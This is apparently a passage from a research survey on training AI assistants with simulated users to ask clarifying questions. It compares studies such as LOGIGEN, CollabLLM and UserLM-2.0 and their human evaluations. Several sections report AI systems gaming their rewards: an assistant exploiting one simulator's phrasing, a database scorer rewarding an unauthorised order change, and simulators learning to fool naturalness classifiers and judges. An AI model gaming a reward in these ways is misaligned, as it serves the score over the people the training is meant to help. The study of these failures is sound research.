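A written profile describes an intent well when the user settled the matter before the conversation, as is usually true of a nut allergy or the date on a cinema ticket. For a taste that the user hasn't thought about, the profile is closer to a prediction of where one conversation might end. If the user would have been equally happy with two dishes and the profile lists only one, the scorer marks the other as a failure.

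A trainer could check which case applies by dividing similar people into two groups and asking each group a different opening question. If the groups end up choosing different dishes, their preferences depended partly on the question, and profiles written in advance would miss this. In training with fixed profiles, nothing the assistant says changes what the user wants. A simulated vegetarian turns down the carbonara however persuasively the assistant offers it, while an undecided person may accept it just because the assistant suggested it.

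### Learning one simulator's habits

An assistant can also exploit a simulator when the reward measures only whether the task was completed. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generated about 20,000 tasks in which an assistant has to bring a database into a particular state, for example by booking a business trip within company rules. A program scores the result by comparing the final database with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

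They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user, once at a temperature of 0.1 and once at 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. If two candidates for the next word have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0, the more likely one comes up about 98% of the time at 0.1. So a phrase that sometimes gets a hint from the simulator at 1.0 may get one almost every time at 0.1.

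The assistant trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards and improved faster than the one trained at 1.0. But its score rose and then fell when GPT-4.1 played the user in testing. On shop tasks, the score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. With GPT-4.1 as the user, the assistant trained at 1.0 stayed level or kept improving, and it eventually overtook the one trained at 0.1. The assistant trained at 0.1 showed no decline when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. Zeng and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state the size of the drop.

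They conclude that the assistant had learned to exploit the simulator's predictable phrasing, but give no examples of phrases that worked. The assistant may instead have trained on too narrow a range of replies and responded poorly to unfamiliar ones. Both explanations fit the curves, and more varied training would help in either case.

Longer training doesn't always make an assistant worse with unfamiliar simulators. In an exploratory experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one assistant with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the tasks, each assistant outscored the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage had disappeared. Both the advantage and its disappearance are uncertain, because each assistant was trained only once and repeated tests of the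 same assistant varied by several points.

Raising the simulator's temperature is easy, but it makes training rewards rise more slowly. It also probably varies the simulator's wording more than its willingness to volunteer information, because the prompt stays the same. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding different models, personas and imperfect behaviour. Their main results also need a test with another simulator, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. Their 32-billion-parameter model completed 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. They compare this with 80.0% for GPT-5, which had GPT-4.1 as its user.

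### Making disclosure depend on the assistant's conduct

People may withhold information for reasons other than a vague question. For example, someone might not mention a tight budget to an assistant that has just lectured them about money. Liu and colleagues model this with a simulated user that has a disclosure gate, a set of rules for how much the user may reveal at each point. The idea comes from *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots in which the user's trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. They use the simulated user to test these chatbots, not to train them.

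Each persona has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. The gate has a level from 0 to 4. Surface facts are available from the start, feelings from level 2 and vulnerabilities only at level 4. After each message from the chatbot, the rules update the level according to what kind of message it was:

- Accurately naming the user's feeling raises the level to 2 if it was lower.
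- Keeping this up for at least two exchanges can raise it to 3.
- Responding well when the user shares a feeling can raise it from 3 to 4.
- Judging or lecturing lowers it by one and makes the user guarded.
- A bland message lowers it to 1 if it was higher.

The simulated user may withhold a detail even when the gate allows the user to reveal it. Otherwise, the chatbot could get every detail on the list by following a formula.

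To test whether what a simulated user revealed depended on how the chatbot behaved, Liu and colleagues ran each persona with a considerate chatbot and with one that did what the persona disliked. A persona scored 1 if it revealed more than surface facts only to the considerate chatbot, −1 if it did so only to the other one, and 0 otherwise. In English, a 235-billion-parameter model averaged 0.14 before fine-tuning, revealing about as much to both chatbots, and 0.68 after fine-tuning on conversations that followed the gate.

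How readily a simulated user opens up can also change how chatbots rank. When Liu and colleagues removed each persona's gate rules from the simulator's training data, at least one of 12 chatbots moved three places in the ranking, compared with at most one place when they reran the reference simulator with a new random seed. When they instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the user, every chatbot's score rose by about half a point, but the ranking hardly changed.

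This realism requires a lot of training data and a large model. The English simulator needed about 22,000 training conversations, and only a version with 122 billion parameters closely reproduced the benchmark's published ranking. Two passes at labelling the chatbots' messages agreed only moderately, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If an assistant were trained against the gate, errors in those labels would lead to errors in its reward.

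An assistant could also exploit the simulator's rules. At level 4, a lecture lowers the level by one and a bland message lowers it by three, although only the lecture makes the user guarded. An assistant trained with this simulator might learn to avoid harmless small talk more than lecturing.

The evidence that people open up the way the gate assumes is mixed. In real conversations, people tended to share deep material after the gate would have opened, but the gate didn't predict how much they eventually shared. A simulator fine-tuned only on real conversations averaged 0.08 on the measure of conduct, compared with 0.61 for one fine-tuned only on synthetic conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that the chatbot behaved well in only about 2% of the rated real conversations, so there was little good conduct to learn from. The gate is therefore based more on a theory of how people open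 up than on observed behavior. Liu and colleagues also note that people may disclose more freely to a machine, which the gate doesn't represent.

They suggest that the same parts could work in other fields but haven't tested this. For clarifying questions, a simulated user might reveal its budget only after the assistant explains why the budget matters. That would teach the assistant to give reasons for its questions, which a simulator that answers every specific question can't do.

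### Removing part of what the user says

Bao and colleagues degraded the simulator's messages without changing the simulator itself. They replaced each sentence after the user's first message with "[inaudible]" with a probability of 20% or 40%. The simulator still saw its full messages, so it behaved like someone who thinks they have been clear. This kept the task and the user's goals the same, whereas prompting the simulator to be vaguer could change its behavior in other ways.

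They used GRPO to train models with full or degraded messages, then tested each one with both. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen3.5-4B on τ²-Bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking hotels and trains:

| Sentences hidden in training | τ²-Bench, none hidden | τ²-Bench, 40% hidden | ToolWOZ, none hidden | ToolWOZ, 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
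| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |
| Mixture of 0, 20 and 40% | 51.0 | 43.1 | 86.1 | 77.8 |

Training with degraded messages didn't reliably help. The model trained with 40% of sentences hidden did no better than the one trained with full messages when both were tested with 40% hidden, and it did worse on τ²-Bench when nothing was hidden. The model trained on the mixture scored highest with 40% hidden, but its leads of about 2 and 3 points are smaller than the 6.1-point spread between three training runs of one setup. With the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, training on the mixture led to a score of 52.0% on ToolWOZ with 40% hidden, compared with 63.7% for training with full messages.

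Asking more questions didn't solve the problem either. A prompt warning that messages might be incomplete made the models ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but success changed by less than two points. The researchers also took 150 places in ToolWOZ conversations where something important seemed to be missing and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the user's message raised the reward by 11 points. Asking the user once to repeat it achieved 41% of that gain, while asking whenever something was hidden achieved only 12%. An audit later found that only 105 of the 150 places were labeled correctly, and on those, asking once achieved 25% of the gain.

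The paper's training method, STAGPO, gave better results. Before each turn, the assistant writes a private note on what the task needs, what is missing and what its recent tool calls returned. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation equal credit. STAGPO adds to this by comparing turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation, and it gives extra credit to the turns that led to success sooner. If two assistants know the area and the number of diners but not the day, the one that asks for the day and then books gets more credit than the one that tries to book without it.

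With 40% of sentences hidden in both training and testing, STAGPO scored 76.8% on ToolWOZ with the 2B model and 81.5% with the 4B model, compared with 72.0% and 74.8% for GRPO. STAGPO models trained with full messages scored 72.9% and 80.8% in the same test, so hiding sentences during training added about 4 points for the 2B model and less than 1 for the 4B model. The researchers trained the 4B model only once in each condition. Most of its advantage over GRPO came from STAGPO's better credit assignment.

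Training on degraded messages can also make more work for the user. In τ²-Bench tests where nothing was hidden, users wrote 28.7 sentences per conversation with the GRPO model trained at 40% and 19.1 with the model trained on full messages, in about the same number of turns.

Hiding sentences doesn't remove the incentive to ask vague questions. In the pasta example, when 40% of the answers are hidden, "Anything else?" gets 0.6 details on average instead of 1, and a specific question gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the vague question still gets twice as much. The assistant can also see from the word "[inaudible]" that something is missing, whereas someone who forgets to mention an allergy leaves no such sign.

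### Telling a leak from a habit or a scoring error

When an assistant does well in simulation and badly elsewhere, the simulated user may be revealing its intent whatever the assistant asks, the assistant may have learned to exploit a pattern in one simulator's replies, or the scorer may be giving high marks to conversations that didn't serve the user. These problems need different fixes, because a stricter prompt for the simulator may stop it from revealing its intent but won't correct the scorer.

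Continuing a conversation in several ways from the same point, as Bao and colleagues did, can help to separate them. The tester picks points where the trained assistant asked a question that scored well, then changes one thing at a time:

| What the tester changes | What stays the same | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question becomes "Go on" | Profile, simulator and scorer | The reply reveals about as much | Leak |
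| Another model plays the user | Profile, question and scorer | The reply reveals much less | Habit |
| A person with the profile scores the result | The finished conversation | The score falls | Scoring error |

Suppose the assistant's questions draw out an average of 0.9 details each. If replacing them with "Go on" still draws out 0.8, the questions contribute very little. If "Go on" draws out only 0.1, but the original questions draw out only 0.3 from another simulator, the assistant has probably learned to rely on how the first simulator behaves. People also volunteer details when someone says "Go on", so the tester needs to measure how many they give before concluding that the simulator leaks information.

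The failure that Deng and colleagues saw is a leak, because the simulated user revealed its goal in response to a question with no content. The pattern in *LOGIGEN* looks more like a habit, because performance fell with a different simulator while the scoring program stayed the same. The skipped confirmations are a scoring error, because the database check gives full marks to an assistant that changes an order without permission, although a person reading the conversation would object. A scoring program can make this kind of error even when its calculations are correct.

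More than one fault may be present, so all three tests are worth running even if the first one finds something. In the audit by Bao and colleagues, 45 of their 150 labels were at least partly wrong, which is a reason to check by hand that the chosen points contain what the tester thinks they do. Another model in the user's role may share the first one's habits, because most chat models learn to be helpful in similar ways. Only a test with people can find the habits that all the simulators share.

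## Whether the training carries over to real people

Deng and colleagues trained and tested their clarifier on the retail and airline tasks of τ-Bench, where a model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, across 165 tasks. Each participant read the customer's instructions and then interacted with an assistant run by GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 simulators and the same assistant to compare simulated customers with human ones.

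### How simulated customers differ from human ones

The study combines six scores into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them compare how people and simulators behave: their style, how much information they give per message, how they express doubt or seek clarification, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each of these four scores is an average of several measures of the form

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

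where *M* is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and *H* is the human rate. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages and people did so in 7.3%, which gives 66.7.

Another score compares how often the assistant succeeds with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The last one compares how the simulator and the participants rate the same conversations. The index is the plain average of all six scores.

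The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of participants scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with each other. More capable models didn't reliably simulate users more faithfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, above GPT-5 at 72.4, and GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, slightly above GPT-4o at 71.2. Across the GPT series, models rated higher as assistants tended to score better, but this didn't hold reliably for the other model families.

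Simulated customers tended to be more polite than real ones, gave more details at once and rarely accused the assistant of anything. The assistant also completed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than with people, up to 77.8% compared with 63.6%.

Instructing a simulator to behave more like the participants didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, a persona prompt based on the study's findings brought some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to the participants', but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

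Simulators also rated the conversations generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the assistant seemed by about half the rating scale. Participants often disagreed with the benchmark's scoring program too, which checks the final state of the database. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, since they couldn't see the database, and later audits found errors in the benchmark itself. Even so, an assistant trained on the program's scores would learn something quite different from how to satisfy these participants.

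The human participants were acting out written instructions and didn't want the flight or the refund themselves, so real customers may be vaguer about what they want, or less patient. The behaviour scores also compare only overall rates, so they don't measure whether a simulator reveals information at the right moment. Suppose half of all people mention their diet when they ask for a recipe, and the other half mention it only if asked. A simulator that mentions it in half of its conversations, whatever the assistant asks, would match the overall rate, but an assistant trained with it would learn that asking makes no difference.

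### Writing documents with a trained assistant

A simulator could differ from people in all these ways and still teach an assistant something useful. Wu and colleagues tested this with *CollabLLM*, the assistant they had trained by looking ahead through simulated conversations. They recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of three anonymous assistants: Llama 3.1 8B without this training, the same model with a prompt that encourages questions, or the trained model. After at least eight exchanges, participants rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

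The headline result is that training raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with the untrained model. The 17.6% seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a rise in the average rating, because it equals the gap between the 56.9% of participants who rated the trained assistant's document "very good" (9 to 10) and the 39.3% who gave the untrained assistant's document that rating. The published percentages fit groups of about 60 people, which would make the standard error of this gap about nine points. The share who rated the document at least "good" hardly differed, at 91.4% for the trained assistant and 88.5% for the untrained one. More people found the trained assistant highly engaging (63.8% compared with 42.6%).

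The comparison with the prompted model is more useful for judging the questions, because both models were meant to ask them. People spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the prompted one. Together, the two time savings imply that the prompted model took about 6% longer than the plain one, so encouraging questions without training slowed people down. Wu and colleagues say that the prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained of getting "the same questions over and over".

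The trained assistant also received some of this criticism. One participant said that it asked them to repeat information they had already given, and that it didn't know enough about a recent sporting event. Another praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", which training with a fixed hidden intent doesn't directly reward.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions. The trained assistant may also have written better drafts, kept its replies shorter or made better suggestions. The researchers don't report how many questions each assistant asked in these conversations. The paper's appendix includes a system prompt that tells an assistant to ask for clarification whenever a message lacks detail, but the researchers don't say which models received it.

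Participants in the study had instructions that made questions easier to accept than they might be for, say, someone who just wants a quick blog post. Before the conversation, they wrote answers to at least six questions about their topic, so they had material ready. They were told to answer the assistant's questions and not to paste in all their notes at once. They also had to complete eight exchanges, so an early question didn't necessarily make the conversation longer.

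### Making a simulator from real conversations

The user in *CollabLLM*'s training was a role-played simulator, meaning a general chat model instructed to act as a user. The main alternative is a fine-tuned simulator, which learns from messages that real users wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, made one as follows:

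1. They took WildChat-1M, a collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They removed duplicates, conversations in other languages and stock prompts that many people had pasted in, which left about 301,000.
2. Another model, Qwen3-32B, read each conversation and wrote a short summary of what the user wanted. This summary became the hidden intent.
3. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to predict the user's messages from the summary and the conversation so far. The assistant's messages stayed in view, but the training loss didn't include them.
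4. They added a marker after each user's last message, so that the simulator also learned when people leave.

In use, the opening message comes from a real user and the simulator writes the user's later messages. If the simulator repeats its previous message, as such models often do, the program samples a new one.

One of the clearest differences between the two kinds of simulator is whether they end the conversation. When Suh and colleagues replayed real conversations, the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped where the person had stopped, whereas the role-played ones almost never did. If an assistant asks pointless questions, a fine-tuned simulator could therefore leave before the assistant has done anything useful, while a role-played one would keep answering.

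### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues used this simulator in an experiment on how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and varied only the simulator. Three were role-played simulators based on the same 14-billion-parameter model as the fine-tuned one. The plainest used almost the same prompt as *CollabLLM*. Another started from a real opening message, and the third also drew a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes typos. Two judge models, given the finished conversation and the hidden intent, scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10.

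They then recruited 283 people to write the same kinds of document as in the *CollabLLM* study. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one at every turn and continued the conversation from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants, for at least five turns each:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
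| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Participants found the assistant trained with the role-played user no better than the untrained model. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, but still chose the untrained model's reply over its reply about four times in ten. They tended to describe the first assistant's writing as stiff and full of bullet points, and the second's as personal and attentive to context, though some found the second's too long or too literary.

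A further test ran each assistant with every simulator, including a second fine-tuned one made from later conversations, which none of the assistants had trained with. The table shows the judges' average score out of 100. Each row has a different simulated user, and each column a different assistant:

| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
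|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-played user does as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned user when both are tested with the role-played user, but it falls about ten points behind with either fine-tuned user. Testing only with the training simulator would have missed this gap. An assistant trained with real openings and role-played follow-ups also fell further behind with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but it kept up when tested with the simulator it was trained with.

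The table ranks the assistants correctly but gets the size of the improvement wrong. The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained model even with the fine-tuned simulated users, but real people noticed no improvement. The judges in this test also provided the training reward, so part of the 12-point gain may come from the assistant learning what those judges score highly.

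Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the next reply and different judge models check it against a list of criteria. Against the untrained model, the assistants trained with the three role-played users won 55.4%, 59.9% and 61.3% of comparisons, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 68.4%. Real opening messages and personas therefore made up part of the difference between plain role-play and the fine-tuned user. The fine-tuned user's advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklist, and was not significant in maths or coding. The assistants ranked in the same order when they repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

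Using a stronger model to role-play users didn't help much. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model behind the persona simulator with the newer Qwen3-32B produced an assistant that won 52.3% of comparisons with the old one (±2.8 points). Suh and colleagues conclude that larger role-played simulators give no significant gain, though their results include one small exception, in which the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B 53.3% of the time (±2.7 points). Size made more difference for fine-tuned simulators. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters had no clear effect, but the assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter simulator beat the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time. Each assistant was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

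It isn't clear that the simulator was needed. In another condition, the assistant read part of a real conversation, wrote one reply and received a score for it, with no simulated user. On WildBench, this assistant was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned user, winning 49.3% of comparisons, and it beat all three trained with role-played users. It was 0.9 to 2.2 points behind when simulators played the user. Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench favours this method, because both involve a single reply to a real conversation, and neither can reward a question whose benefit comes later. They didn't test this assistant with people.

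### Why the two studies disagree

Both *CollabLLM* and the weakest assistant in the later study learned from a role-played user with nearly the same instructions. People preferred one to its untrained version but not the other. The studies differ in much more than their results:

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Role-played user | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 14B |
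| Reward | Task success, length and interactivity | Helpfulness |
| Replies in early training | GPT-4o's, selected by the reward | The assistant's own |
| What participants did | Rated one assistant | Chose between two replies at each turn |

Chance could account for some of the disagreement. Suppose someone picks one participant at random from each of two groups in the *CollabLLM* study, counts a "very good" document as beating any other, and splits the ties. The trained assistant would win 50 + (56.9 − 39.3)/2 = 58.8% of the time, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. That is 1.6 standard errors from the 50.6% in the later study. This calculation is rough because it reduces a ten-point scale to two grades, but by this measure the two results conflict less than "a clear gain" and "no gain" suggest.

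Wu and colleagues first trained their models on conversations in which GPT-4o played the assistant, and only later on the models' own replies. This detail is in the paper's appendix, but it seems to matter more than that placement suggests. A small model that copies selected replies from a much stronger one may well write better documents, whether or not it asks good questions. Separating these two effects would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o replies chosen without looking ahead, because an untrained Llama model isn't a sufficient baseline. Suh and colleagues trained their assistants only on the assistants' own replies, so copying a stronger model can't explain their results.

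The reward is another likely cause. *CollabLLM* rewarded interactivity, which favours questions, while the later study's judges scored replies on fit with the user's intent, usefulness and clarity. A cooperative role-played user already makes its wishes fairly plain, so an assistant could score well on helpfulness by writing complete drafts. Participants described the text as thorough, polished and rather stiff, which fits this explanation.

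The way participants judged the assistants in the later study also put questions at a disadvantage. If one assistant asks "Who is the post for?" and the other writes a draft, the participant faces the same problem as someone who rates single replies for preference tuning. If the participant chooses the question, both assistants see the answer and can use it in their next reply, so the one that asked gains no lasting advantage. In the *CollabLLM* study, by contrast, each person stayed with one assistant and rated the result at the end, so a good question could improve the rating.

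Model size is harder to judge as an explanation. A 3-billion-parameter assistant may be too small to learn when a question is worth asking, and its untrained version may be so weak that writing quality decides every comparison. Similar results at 1.5 billion parameters don't rule this out, because that model is also small. The task is a less convincing explanation, since both studies used the same three kinds of document.

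The later experiment is better evidence about simulators because it varied only the simulator. It shows that training with a role-played user can produce large gains in simulation and none with real people. It doesn't show that this happens with every reward or assistant, and *CollabLLM* may be an exception.

Suh and colleagues compared general preferences on writing tasks with a 3-billion-parameter assistant. They didn't measure whether the fine-tuned user taught the assistant to ask better questions, or more of them, which is the study's most important limit for clarifying questions. In the explanations they quote, participants mention length, tone, headings and detail, but not questions. Pranav M R and colleagues came closer to measuring this with their image task, because both of their assistants asked a question at every turn. But that task is much narrower than helping someone write,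 and it compares a trained questioner with an untrained one, so it doesn't test whether asking works better than answering.

This kind of fine-tuned simulator may also be poorly suited, as it stands, to training an assistant to ask questions. It was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those models asked clarifying questions as rarely as the ones Shaikh and colleagues tested, the data contains few examples of people answering them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that an assistant changes during training and can lead the simulator into conversations unlike any in its training data. They suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but note that this could prevent the assistant from learning to ask questions whose benefits appear later in the conversation.

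The hidden intent is only a short summary. If a summary says that someone wants a quick pasta recipe but leaves out that they are vegetarian, the simulator has to invent an answer to a question about diet. The judges see the same summary, so they can't tell whether that answer made the recipe better for this person.

### Simulators that are realistic and stay on task

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four models that other researchers had fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general models. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat in much the same way as the simulator of Suh and colleagues. It scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also used 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

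Both results can hold because the two studies needed different things from the simulated user. A τ-Bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, whereas a WildChat user has a loose goal and can react to whatever the assistant writes. Suh and colleagues expect their simulator to struggle on τ-Bench because customers talk differently there and the instructions are much longer than the summaries it was trained on. Training a model to ask clarifying questions requires a simulated user with both abilities. For example, it has to remember that it can't eat nuts and mention this only when a person would.

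Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, try to combine the two. They fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on users' messages from WildChat and then improve it by reinforcement learning, with the reward

quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's detailed goals that the simulator mentions. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier labels the conversation as a real user's. The last term rewards the simulator for leaving once it has mentioned everything and penalises it for leaving sooner.

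The researchers retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations, because when they left it fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Assistants exploit simulated users in a similar way.

The user simulator UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of test intents, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues. A valid conversation covers at least 80% of the goals, ends properly and passes as human with at least one of three detectors, which is a fairly lenient standard. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, stayed on task when prompted to simulate users, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed the test for naturalness, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0.

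*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on training a simulator to sound like a particular person. The simulator reads someone's earlier messages and writes what that person might say next. A judge model compares this with the person's real message and gives a score *s* from 1, if the real message is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated message looks more human. The reward is (min(*s*, 5) − 1)/6. It caps *s* at 5 because in early experiments the simulator learned to look more human to the judge than actual people do.

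They then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. In chat conversations, participants chose the simulator's message 57% of the time (±5 points), compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. In Reddit discussions, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, so a rate above 50% isn't obviously a success. It may mean that the simulator still exaggerates the traits that make a message look like it came from the person being imitated.

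Neither study trained an assistant with the new simulator, so neither shows whether people would prefer the resulting assistant. How realistic a simulator's text is may not predict this. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine measures. Only some of these, such as similarity of meaning and ending the conversation at the right time, roughly tracked the quality of the trained assistants, while others, such as word length and capitalization, didn't.

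Both simulators would also need changes before they could teach an assistant to ask clarifying questions. The one trained to pass as a particular person has no hidden goal in its prompt, only that person's history and description. UserLM-2.0 has a goal, but its reward for coverage doesn't depend on what the assistant asks. With an ordinary Qwen model as the assistant, UserLM-2.0 brought up 88% of the goals on average. If it mentions a nut allergy on the third turn whether or not anyone asks, the assistant can wait for that information instead of asking for it.
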